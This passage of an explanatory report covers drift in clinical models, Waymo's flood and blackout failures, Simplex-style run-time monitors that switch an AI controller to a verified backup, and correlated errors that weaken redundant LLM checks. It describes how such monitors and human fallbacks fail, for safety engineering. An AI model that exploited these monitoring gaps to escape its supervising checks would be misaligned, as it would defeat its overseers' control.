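| C, diagnostic support | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| D, outcome risk from scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

In systems A and B, calibration worsened before AUROC did. A hospital that tracked only AUROC would have seen almost no change for six months, while the risk scores used to decide who gets an urgent review were already miscalibrated. System D fits this pattern less well because its AUROC fell early and by more than any other system's.

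Kopanitsa also found that loss of calibration correlated with missing inputs in all four systems and with late-arriving data in three, but hardly at all with changes in patient demographics. In the two acute-care systems, the missing inputs were mostly recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished nursing notes. A hospital can count missing fields as soon as the model runs, whereas the outcome labels for system C took two to eight weeks. These correlations are a good reason to monitor missing data, but they are a poor basis for a general law because they come from one organisation and were reported by a single author who anonymised the systems.

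*Emerging algorithmic bias* reports that models predicting death, readmission and pneumonia in surgical patients all lost accuracy and calibration between 2014 and 2023. Repeated recalibration stabilised the calibration of all three but restored accuracy only for the readmission model.

A drift detector on the inputs would not necessarily have predicted the decline. Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, tested whether input drift predicts a drop in performance, using a model that classifies tissue images as tumour or normal. The slides came from five hospitals in the WILDS collection. Three hospitals that shared a scanner type served as the reference, and the other two, each with a different scanner, served as new sites. Every drift measure rose sharply at both new sites. MMD was about 25 times its normal level at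 each, and the Mahalanobis distance was about 130 times normal at one and 270 times at the other.

At the first new hospital, the model's AUROC fell by about 0.25, a severe drop. At the second, AUROC rose slightly, even though the Mahalanobis distance was twice as large. A detector monitoring the inputs would have flagged both hospitals and given a stronger warning for the second, where the model's performance had not declined.

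Kore and colleagues found a similar gap in 239,235 chest X-rays from three hospital sites near Toronto. When COVID-19 arrived in March 2020, a detector that combined image features with the model's outputs picked up the change after some delay, while the average AUROC for 14 conditions barely moved. They conclude that hospitals should monitor inputs as well as performance, because an average over 14 conditions can hide a serious loss in one. Their tests support this concern, since results for single conditions were more sensitive than the average. But a hospital that had withdrawn the model at the first drift alarm would have lost a tool that still worked on average.

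In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a model on emergency visits to a hospital in Perth, Australia, in 2016 and 2017 to predict at triage which patients would need a bed. They then ran it on the 455,496 visits of the next six years. The patients' stated complaints drifted severely, with a stability index above 0.25 in all but one quarter. How well the model withstood this drift depends on the measure used. AUROC averaged 0.875 over those years, compared with 0.860 in training, but the forecast of beds needed, calculated by adding up the individual probabilities, was wrong by an average of 7.42 beds a day.

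Both figures can be true because AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients. The hospital had about 208 arrivals a day, so an error of 7.42 beds is a net error of about 3.6 percentage points in each patient's probability. Errors that small don't reorder many patients, but they add up when they are all in the same direction, much as in the winter pneumonia example. The input drift was a fair guide to the accuracy of the bed forecasts but useless for judging the ranking. Regular retraining cut the bed error to between four and five beds. The study replayed old records, so it doesn't capture how staff would have responded to the forecasts.

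A change that seems important may also go undetected. When two of the Toronto hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, a blood test for heart damage, Subasri and colleagues detected no shift. They did detect one when another change affected how often one hospital ordered two other blood tests, and AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. Their detector may have missed the troponin change because it used a model's outputs rather than the raw laboratory values.

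A milder case occurred at Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health provider that uses a model to pick out chronic patients for follow-up by a nurse. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes how Clalit's monitoring system flagged a change in one of the model's 48 inputs, a blood enzyme, in mid-2023. Investigators traced the change to a new laboratory test kit introduced that March. The system took months to catch it, although the data were available every day. The harm was small, since after 18 months about 1% of patients would have had a risk score off by more than one percentage point.

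After an alarm, a team wants to know whether the model is still good enough. Guan and Zhou propose watching the model's confidence, measured as the average distance of its probabilities from 50%. Confidence fell at the site where AUROC collapsed and rose at the other. They report this for 20 batches per site, but the batches are resamples of the same two hospitals, so the evidence amounts to two cases. A confidence measure would also miss most concept shift, in which a model's confidence stays the same for answers that are no longer right.

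*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) presents a more laborious method. The same shift in the data can come from a real change in the population or from a fault in the software that prepares the inputs, and the two affect a model differently. The method uses older data with known answers to reproduce the observed change from each source separately, then measures the effect on the model. In tests with simulated faults in real datasets, this separation generally improved estimates of current performance and of how much a repair would gain. The method addresses the right question but, like reweighting, needs old data that resemble the new conditions.

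### Robotaxis in floodwater

When old data do not cover a condition, the only protection left is to keep the system away from it. An operational design domain does this by limiting q(x), but it works only if someone recognises in time that conditions are about to leave the domain. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, repeatedly had trouble with this in 2026.

On 20 April, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and drove in, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that in the San Antonio incident behind the recall, the water swept the car into a creek.

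The car's sensors had detected the water, but its software did not stop the car in response, so a better detector would have made no difference.

Waymo first responded, on the same day, by shrinking the operating domain, which required no new driving skill. It used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from times and places with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads, and then recalled 3,791 vehicles. In its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA called the measure interim, listed the remedy as "not supplied" and required an amended report.

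Nine days later a storm hit Atlanta. AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) describes one passenger whose ride got stuck three times, so that a 20-minute commute took two and a half hours. The car first got stuck when it tried to pull over for safety in a flooded church car park. About 15 minutes later it drove into a flooded road at normal speed.

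Waymo told AJC that the flooding came before the National Weather Service had sent a flash-flood advisory, which is one of the inputs to its weather monitoring. A boundary that depends on warnings can't take effect until they are issued, and it covers only flooding from causes that trigger warnings. Waymo did not answer when AJC asked what a car would do if a burst water main flooded the street.

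By 21 May, Waymo had halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, and service in San Antonio had been suspended since April. Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* also lists Nashville.

Waymo's next large test came on 18 November 2026, when central San Francisco had its heaviest rain for that date since 1918. This time the company had tracked the storm for hours beforehand and reduced the number of cars in service, according to a spokesperson cited in Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). At least five cars still got stuck on flooded streets, by the mayor's count. One passenger sat at a flooded intersection for half an hour before remote operators moved the car to the right-hand lane.

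CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* reported that Waymo suspended the whole Bay Area service at around 11 a.m. Cars were already blocking traffic by then. The service resumed the next day.

Reducing the fleet lowers the number of cars that can encounter a flood, but it does not help the cars still out, which face the same streets with the same software. The public reports do not give the number of cars on the road or the size of the cut, so it is impossible to judge from them whether the reduction helped much. The recall may not have helped much either, because its restrictions were for flooded higher-speed roads and several of these cars stopped at ordinary city intersections. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) concluded that the flooding problem may be harder to solve than it looks.

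When forecasters predicted more storms for the following week, Waymo did not wait for the water. It closed the Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on Monday 23 November, ahead of the expected rain and flooding, according to L.A. Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026), and gave no date for reopening. (The company had by then also taken its cars off freeways everywhere, over incidents in construction zones.)

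The four responses involve much the same trade-off as the CUSUM threshold. Waymo excluded certain roads at certain times in April and whole cities in May. On 18 November it suspended part of a fleet and then all of it, and on 23 November it suspended service across a whole region before the storm arrived. Closing a wider area earlier strands fewer cars but cancels more rides, including some on days when the streets would have stayed passable. Because a stranded car can block an ambulance, closing too early is the better error. But Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, told TTNews in May that a robotaxi service cannot avoid bad weather forever, because the rest of the world has to function in it. He expected Waymo to need data from flooded roads, which a fleet kept in the depot when it rains cannot collect, and thought that getting it would probably take a lot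 of supervised driving.

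## Automatic fallback to a simpler or safer mode

Closing a robotaxi service before a storm works only if the company acts in time. A car already on a flooded street needs an onboard fallback, which at driving speed has to act faster than a person in a control room could.

The usual design is run-time assurance, in which a simple program supervises a complex one while it runs. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to let engineers test new controllers on safety-critical systems and update control software without taking those systems offline. Engineers now also use it with neural networks that control machines.

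A Simplex system has two controllers and a monitor. A capable AI controller normally drives the machine, but nobody can check what it would do on every possible input. The backup controller is simple enough for engineers to prove how it behaves, and it may do nothing except brake. Many times a second, the monitor selects which controller is in charge. If the monitor and the backup are correct, the machine stays safe however badly the AI controller behaves, so engineers only have to verify those two small parts.

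*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the backup does not have to do the AI controller's job. For example, a car whose backup can only brake will not take its passenger to the destination once the backup takes over. The owner accepts that loss of function in exchange for a guarantee.

### When the monitor has to switch

A car heading towards a wall at 20 m/s from one metre away has not crashed yet, but no backup can prevent the crash. The monitor therefore has to keep the car inside the recoverable set rather than wait until it is in an unsafe state. The recoverable set contains every state (position, speed and so on) from which the backup could take over immediately and keep the system safe from then on.

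At each step, the monitor predicts the state that the AI controller's proposed action would lead to. If that state is in the recoverable set, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the backup takes over. A system that starts in the set can then never leave it, because the monitor has checked every action the AI controller takes, and the backup's actions by definition keep the system in the set.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, give a version of this check that a fighter jet's computer can run in flight. Let h(x) be the safety margin in state x, such as the height above a minimum altitude, so that h is negative when the jet breaks the limit. Let φ(θ, x) be the state that the backup would reach from x after θ seconds. The computer simulates the backup for T seconds and calculates

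h_R(x) = min{ min h(φ(θ, x)) for θ from 0 to T, h_b(φ(T, x)) }

where h_b is zero or more only in states where the backup can remain safe indefinitely. The state x is recoverable if h_R(x) is at least zero. The first term requires that the backup never breaks the limit on the way, and the second that it ends somewhere it can stay. Their backup is a level 180-degree turn, and it ends when the jet is flying back the way it came.

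For a car that brakes for a stationary obstacle, the recoverable set has a simple formula. If v is the speed, a the braking deceleration and τ the delay before the brakes act, the car needs a distance of

d = vτ + v²/(2a)

A car travelling at 20 m/s that brakes at 5 m/s² after a 0.5 s delay covers 10 m before the brakes act and 40 m while braking, so the monitor must switch to the fallback mode at least 50 m from the obstacle. If it switches at 45 m, the car hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s, or 25 km/h.

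| Conditions | Distance needed | Impact speed if the monitor switches at 50 m |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s, braking at 5 m/s², 0.5 s delay | 50 m | None |
| The same with a 1 s delay | 60 m | 10 m/s |
| The same as the first on a wet road, braking at 3 m/s² | 77 m | 13 m/s |
| The same as the first, but at 30 m/s | 105 m | 23 m/s |

NIST's criterion covers changes such as the wet road. A monitor that assumes dry-road braking hands the car over in a state that the backup can't recover from on a wet road, and the proof doesn't apply because it also assumed dry-road braking. Engineers can assume the worst plausible braking instead, but then the car has to drive more slowly or the backup will take over more often.

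The monitor also has to detect obstacles from far enough away. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple geometric detector that works on lidar (laser ranging). It is guaranteed to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if y ≥ kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the software. If detection of an obstacle is guaranteed only up to 50 m away, the car in the example may not exceed 20 m/s. Lower obstacles have a shorter guaranteed range, so the car must drive more slowly to protect a person lying on the road than one who is standing.

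### Trials on a robot, a jet and a satellite

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, built a Simplex system for a wheeled delivery robot that had to stay within 1 m of its path. They first simulated it with the same equations of motion they had used to calculate the recoverable set. In each run they reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds. Looking one control step (0.05 s) ahead was enough to keep the robot within the limit in all 4,000 runs.

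They then injected faults on the real robot as it drove around circles, and varied how far ahead the monitor looked.

| Look-ahead | Takeovers by the backup | Breaches of the 1 m limit | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 0.5 s | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

The real robot strayed more than 11 m with the look-ahead that had been proved sufficient in theory. The equations left out effects such as wheel slip and slow actuators, so the robot was often already outside its true recoverable set by the time the monitor switched. A more detailed simulator suggested that 0.5 s would be enough, which was nearly right. Jäger and colleagues found the final margin by experiment, so the physical robot's safety depends on testing as well as on the proof.

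A neural network trained to imitate a person steering the robot also drove it. With a look-ahead of 0.6 s, the network completed three runs on an urban track and never strayed more than 0.41 m. The backup took over about once per run, for a second or so at most, not counting switches at the start and end caused by jumps in the planned path. Three runs are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that a backup can supervise a network without constantly interrupting it.

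Singletary and colleagues tested their system on a modified F-16 in September 2024, in 14 test scenarios over five flights. It supervised a human pilot, who deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, airspace and g-force. Instead of switching outright, the system blends the two commands:

command = (1 − λ) · pilot + λ · backup, with λ = exp(−β · max(0, h_R))

λ is close to 0 far inside the recoverable set, where the pilot flies normally, and rises to 1 at the edge, where the backup has full control. The constant β sets how sharply control passes from the pilot to the backup.

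The jet stayed within its altitude and airspace limits throughout. It exceeded the 4 g limit by fractions of a g because the real actuators were more complicated than the model, a problem much like the robot's. The system also began to intervene rather far above the minimum altitude, and the jet bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against the system. The result probably carries over to an AI pilot, since the system treats commands the same way whatever their source, but the flights did not test this.

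Blending two controllers' commands is smoother than switching between controllers but harder to prove safe, as Jäger and colleagues note, because the commands can cancel out. If one controller steers left around a tree and the other steers right, averaging their commands leads straight into the tree.

A fallback can be even simpler where doing nothing is safe. Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *LeLaR*, describe the first AI controller to turn a satellite in orbit, which they began testing on the 4.2 kg InnoCube in October 2025. An independent monitor would shut the controller off if, for example, the satellite rotated faster than 20 degrees per second. The satellite would then send no commands to its actuators and tumble, which is harmless because its solar panels collect enough power in any orientation. The network pointed the satellite to within one degree and the monitor never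 had to intervene, which is good evidence for the controller but leaves the fallback without a track record in orbit.

### The cost of false switches

Bansal and colleagues measured the benefits and drawbacks of a backup in a driving simulator. To simulate a failure to detect an obstacle, they made the car repeat the actions its neural network had chosen on an empty road. With a parked obstacle in its lane, the car crashed in all ten runs when the network drove alone, but never crashed with a Simplex version that braked to a full stop.

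They then moved the obstacle to the neighbouring lane, close to the car's path. The network alone now finished every route safely, while the Simplex version finished only one in ten because it kept braking for an obstacle it could have passed. A third version used the lane markings the network had detected. It braked for obstacles in its own lane, eased off the accelerator for those in the next lane, and ignored the rest. This version finished seven routes in ten and also had no crashes. The test counted every full stop as an unfinished route, although a real car could often have driven on after a pause. The obstacles never moved, there was no other traffic, and all sensors worked, so real streets would be harder for every version.

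In another experiment, the safety layer gave the planning software the obstacle's location and let it try again before overriding it. The car finished 29 of 39 runs this way, usually by changing lanes early enough.

Even a very low rate of false alarms can cause many needless stops, because a monitor makes so many decisions. A monitor that checks 20 times a second makes 72,000 checks an hour. If one check in a million gives a false alarm, a car stops without cause about every 14 hours of driving. A fleet of 3,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day would have more than 2,100 such stops a day, some of them in front of a driver who is following too closely.

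The monitor could wait for two alarms in a row, which would remove most false alarms from random sensor noise. At 20 m/s the wait adds only a metre to the stopping distance, so it is worth doing, but it does not help when a drifting plastic bag looks solid for a whole second.

A monitor that looks further ahead tends to raise more false alarms because its predictions become less certain. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that the false-rejection rate on simulated drives without faults rose from 1% with a look-ahead of one step to 11% with six, but fell to 2% with eight, so the figures are probably too noisy to show a reliable trend. Monitors that looked only one or two steps ahead reacted too late to faults.

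Engineers must also decide when the AI controller gets control back. If it regained control as soon as the machine re-entered the recoverable set, the same fault could push the machine out again, and control would switch rapidly between the AI controller and the fallback. Jäger and colleagues' monitor returns control only once the robot is well inside a smaller region around the path. This works for brief faults, but a network that has misread a scene will probably misread it again. It therefore makes sense to require a person's approval after a serious fault, as InnoCube's operators did by making every restart manual.

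### Backups that fail together

Simplex needs a safety check that a computer can make immediately, such as measuring a distance. The insurance company in the earlier example has no such check, since it may take weeks to learn a claim's correct category. A common substitute is redundancy. The company could run a second model and send a claim to a clerk whenever the two models assign it different categories.

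How much this helps depends on whether the models fail on the same claims. Let X be 1 if the first component fails and 0 if it works, let Y be the same for the second, and let each fail with probability p. Both variables have variance p(1 − p). Their correlation ρ is their covariance, E[XY] − p², divided by that variance. Since E[XY] is the probability that both fail,

P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

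If p = 0.01 and failures are independent (ρ = 0), the chance that both fail is 0.01%, as with the two servers earlier. With a correlation of 0.5, the chance is 0.5%, about fifty times as high.

| Correlation ρ | Probability that both fail, for p = 1% | One joint failure in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 10,000 cases |
| 0.01 | 0.02% | 5,000 cases |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 920 cases |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 200 cases |
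| 1 (identical failures) | 1% | 100 cases |

Even a correlation of 0.1 makes joint failures 11 times as common as they would be with no correlation. The correlation would also be easy to miss, because a test with 1,000 cases would produce about one joint failure on average, and often none.

*GURU* (2026) cites operating experience with nuclear digital control systems, where the main common-cause concern was faults in ordinary software that every identical copy shared. The established defence is to build the backup to a different design.

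Language models from different companies make many of the same mistakes, which may limit how well one can back up another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second, compared with 33% and 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures, which suggests that redundancy may become less useful as models improve.

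In one case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the models. A buyer who chose these two for diversity would have gained almost no diversity in their errors.

Suppose two models each sort 10% of claims wrongly. If their errors were independent and each wrong choice fell at random among three categories, they would agree on a wrong category for about 0.3% of claims. With a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong on 5.5% of claims, and if they then agree 60% of the time, 3.3% of claims go to the wrong desk without a warning. The second model is still worth having because it catches about two thirds of the first one's errors, but about ten times as many errors get through as would if the errors were independent.

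Adding more models may not solve this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting provides no way to tell which one.

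Confidence may not reveal errors that models share. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) examined hard science questions that both GPT-4.1 and a Claude model got wrong, and found that both were highly confident in the wrong answers they shared. The comparison covered only 12 such questions, and the excess agreement was not statistically significant.

Some of this agreement comes from the questions. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that raw agreement is misleading because certain wrong options attract almost every model, and it corrects for this using the other models' errors on the same question. The correction helps a researcher who wants to know whether two models share a flaw, but it makes no difference to the insurance company, which will miss the error whether the cause is a shared flaw or a tempting wrong answer.

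A backup that works by another method is therefore a better choice than another model of the same kind. For claims, the backup could be a short list of fixed rules, such as sending every claim above a certain amount to a clerk. Bansal and colleagues' geometric detector works differently from the network it supervises, and they prove that it must not use anything the network's obstacle detection depends on, since one fault could then disable both. It may use the lane markings, which the network's obstacle detection does not depend on. But both layers of their car read the lidar, and the guarantee assumes that no sensor fails, so a lidar fault could still disable both.

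### When stopping is the wrong fallback

In automated driving, the goal of the fallback is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. SAE J3016, the industry standard that defines the levels of driving automation, calls this state a minimal risk condition. A robotaxi must be able to reach it without a driver.

Stopping is a good default for a self-driving car, because a stationary car can't drive into anything. But stopping can still be dangerous in the fast lane of a motorway, on a railway crossing or in the path of an ambulance. In May 2026, a Waymo car in Atlanta pulled over for safety in a flooded car park. During the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights and blocked junctions.

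The best-known failure of a fallback in driving happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging the woman about 20 feet (6 m) underneath the car at up to 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, the company recalled 950 cars in November, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business at the end of 2024.

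The car had already stopped and should have stayed stopped. The pullover manoeuvre that injured her further was also a fallback, meant for minor collisions after which a stationary car would be a hazard to traffic. Whether a car should stop at once or pull over depends on the situation.

Engineers usually reply that a car should have several graded fallbacks, chosen by context. After a minor sensor fault on a motorway, it could drive slowly to the hard shoulder. It could ease off the accelerator for an obstacle beside its lane and brake hard for one in its lane. After any crash that might involve a person, it should stay still. Each milder fallback needs its own monitor, because a car creeping towards the shoulder must still be able to stop if something moves into its path.

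Bansal and colleagues' results support this reply, since the graded version completed seven times as many routes as the one that could only stop. But every extra fallback adds a choice that the software can get wrong. Cruise's software had at least two responses to a crash and chose the wrong one. Jäger and colleagues' robot had a similar problem on a small scale. Its monitor could switch between a slower backup that could recover from more states and a faster one that could recover from fewer. In simulation, having both backups let the main controller stray slightly further before a takeover. On the real robot with a look-ahead of 0.5 s, each backup stayed within the limit when used alone, and all three breaches occurred when the monitor could use both.

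The choice should depend on the harm from each possible mistake as well as on what probably happened. Pulling over is better only if qD is less than rH, where q is the chance that a person is under the car, D is the harm of dragging them, r is the chance that another vehicle hits the stationary car, and H is the harm of that collision. If the two harms are about equal and r is one in 1,000, the car should stay still unless it is more than 99.9% sure that nobody is underneath. Software that is 95% sure of a harmless side impact is well below that level, so it should keep the car where it is and call a person.

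## People and alternative suppliers as the fallback

A car that stays where it is and calls for help needs a person free to answer. Operators save money by having one team of remote helpers serve a whole fleet, since few cars usually need help at once. If the fleet sends an average of 100 requests a minute, and the cars get into difficulty independently, the number in any given minute has a standard deviation of about √100, or 10. A team that can answer 140 a minute has a margin of four standard deviations and will hardly ever fall behind by chance. But a power cut puts hundreds of cars in the same difficulty within the same hour, so a margin calculated for independent requests can't be relied on.

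### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases the car also requests confirmation from a remote helper and waits for the answer before going. Waymo introduced these confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment, according to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its first public account of the day's events.

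Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing of 30 January to the California Public Utilities Commission, which issues permits for robotaxi services. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point. The first signals failed at around noon, and for some hours the cars handled them without notable trouble. The blackout also hit Waymo's own facilities, so at about 3 p.m. it began calling some cars back to the depot. At about 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose far above their usual number, the helpers answered more slowly, and some cars stood waiting at junctions where the signals were out. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

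Over those eleven hours the fleet logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, the commission's measure of a car that cannot proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest by hand. Waymo pointed out that some of the stops were unrelated to dark signals. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counted at least 63 manual retrievals in its summary of a hearing on 2 March. SFCTA also wrote there that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that is roughly the number of stops, which averaged nearly two per car.

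The 96% figure does not account for how long each stop lasted, so a car that drove on after three minutes counts the same as one that drove on after fifty. At the hearing, Waymo's representatives declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed with the police, fire and emergency departments, lists 42 incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six the previous Saturday. Dispatchers called Waymo's first-responder hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. An ambulance sent out at 5:14 p.m. encountered a disabled Waymo on the way and arrived 40 minutes late.

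Emergency services were the last fallback for a stuck car, and the blackout had overloaded them too. Calls to 911 were about 40% above average that day, and calls to the fire department were 58% above average. There had been a warning six months earlier, on 8 June 2025, when 911 dispatchers made five calls to the hotline, totalling 38 minutes, without an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

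The city and Waymo disagree on several points. On the evening of the blackout, the mayor was again texting Waymo's chief executive, in messages published in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). The chief executive wrote at 8:24 p.m. that the locations had been clear since before 7 p.m.

| | Waymo | City agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the trouble | About 5 p.m. | A Waymo was in the firefighters' way at the burning substation at about 2:20 p.m. |
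| End of the trouble | Reported locations clear before 7 p.m. | Incident reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m. |
| Cars that first responders moved | Two known instances | At least four incidents |

Differing definitions may explain some of this. Waymo's 5 p.m. refers to dark signals, and the car at the substation may have stopped for another reason. The city warns that its figures are too low because staff put their duties ahead of paperwork. But residents made most of the reports, and they may have reported cars they would normally have ignored because videos of stuck robotaxis were all over social media that day. The late peak is easier to explain, because suspending a service stops new rides but the cars already out still have to cross dark junctions to return.

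### How the queue grows

Nobody outside the companies can reconstruct the queue of 20 December. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies the office asked, including Waymo, refused to disclose how often their remote assistants step in. The numbers below are therefore invented, except for the size of the team, which matches Waymo's. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for 3,000 cars.

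If each of 70 helpers needs 30 seconds per request, together they clear 140 a minute. Suppose a blackout raises the requests from 100 a minute to 200. The backlog B then grows by 60 a minute and reaches 1,800 after half an hour. A car that joins the queue at that point waits for the 1,800 ahead of it:

wait = B / (requests cleared per minute) = 1,800 / 140 ≈ 13 minutes

When power returns and requests fall to 100 a minute, the team has spare capacity for only 40 more a minute, so it needs another 45 minutes to clear the backlog.

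| Surge of 30 minutes | Cleared per minute | Backlog at the end | Wait at the end | Time to clear afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 helpers, 30 seconds each, 200 requests a minute | 140 | 1,800 | 13 minutes | 45 minutes |
| The same with 80 helpers | 160 | 1,200 | 7.5 minutes | 20 minutes |
| The same as the first, but 40 seconds each | 105 | 2,850 | 27 minutes | 9.5 hours |
| The same as the first, but 150 requests a minute | 140 | 300 | 2 minutes | 7.5 minutes |

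If each request takes ten seconds longer, the wait doubles and the backlog lasts all night. This could realistically happen, because a junction full of confused drivers takes longer to judge than a quiet one. Cutting requests by a quarter would shorten the wait about as much as hiring 23 more helpers.

The example only works with several thousand cars in the blackout area, since 829 cars cannot form a queue of 1,800. A team answering 140 cars a minute could reach all 829 in six minutes. If Waymo's helpers were anywhere near that fast, something else must also have caused the longer jams.

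One possible explanation is that stuck cars block other cars. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith noticed some robotaxis blocking others in pictures from that evening. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he speculates that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could also make delays spiral well beyond what a shortage of helpers would explain. The arithmetic supports him. If every 20 waiting cars cause one extra request a minute from cars they block, then in the first case of the table a backlog of B cars grows by 60 + B/20 a minute and passes 800 after about ten minutes. At 800, the extra requests reach 40 a minute, which is all the team's spare capacity on a normal day. Past 800, the queue keeps growing even after the lights come back on, until the operator takes cars off the road or frees the ones at the front of each jam first.

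### Waymo's changes and its critics

Waymo told the commission that a sudden rise in requests about dead signals now sets off an internal alert, so that staff can act sooner. It said staff can also now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of confirmations they request. At the hearing, the company added that it was training hotline staff and had set up a triage system for urgent problems.

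By the arithmetic above, reducing the requests is the right priority. But it removes a check that Waymo once thought worth having, and the public filings contain no data on how well cars cross dark junctions without it. The remedy also applies only to traffic lights. Trock (2026) reported in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that idling Waymos ran out of battery in the holiday gridlock of early July 2026 and blocked traffic for hours. Remote helpers cannot move a car with a flat battery, so those cars needed recovery crews, and a single event can also strand more cars than the crews can handle.

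Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on self-driving car safety, told Fortune that the blackout was an "operational management failure", because the company could not help so many cars at once. It did not look to him like a software failure in the cars. He said the company should have suspended the service as soon as the cars had trouble. He is largely right about the timing. If the operator in the example had stopped the surge after five minutes, 300 cars would have been waiting and the team would have caught up in under eight minutes. But suspending the service when the first traffic signals failed would have been too early, because by Waymo's account the cars coped for the next few hours. A sensible time to suspend it is when the queue of cars waiting for help begins to grow, which is close to what Waymo's new alert detects.

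Koopman also asked what would have happened in an earthquake. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), he argues that regulators should require some proof that companies can handle one. In the same article Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, calls for federal rules that guarantee backup remote operations in a catastrophe. Backup helpers would have relieved the queue in December. They would be no use in an earthquake that brought down the mobile network, because, as Smith points out, the cars could then receive no remote assistance at all. For that case the car needs an onboard fallback that gets it out of the traffic lane without anyone's permission. (The city wants regulators to require emergency plans and joint exercises as well.)

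### Outages of hosted language models

A company that rents a language model over the internet has a similar plan for outages, with another supplier in place of the remote helper, and will need it fairly often. Suppliers publish their availability figures, averaged over all customers and models. Uptime Institute (2026) reported Anthropic's figure for late April, Anthropic (2026) gave its August figure on its status page, and Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* collected figures for early September. An API is the interface through which a customer's software calls the model.

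| Service | 90 days to | Availability | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude API | Late April 2026 | 99.05% | About 20 hours |
| Claude API | 26 August 2026 | 99.46% | About 12 hours |
| Claude website | 4 September 2026 | 99.4% | About 13 hours |
| ChatGPT | 4 September 2026 | 99.64% | About 8 hours |
| OpenAI API | 4 September 2026 | 99.94% | About 1.3 hours |

Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, considers 99.05% substandard for business use. All these figures leave out silent degradation.

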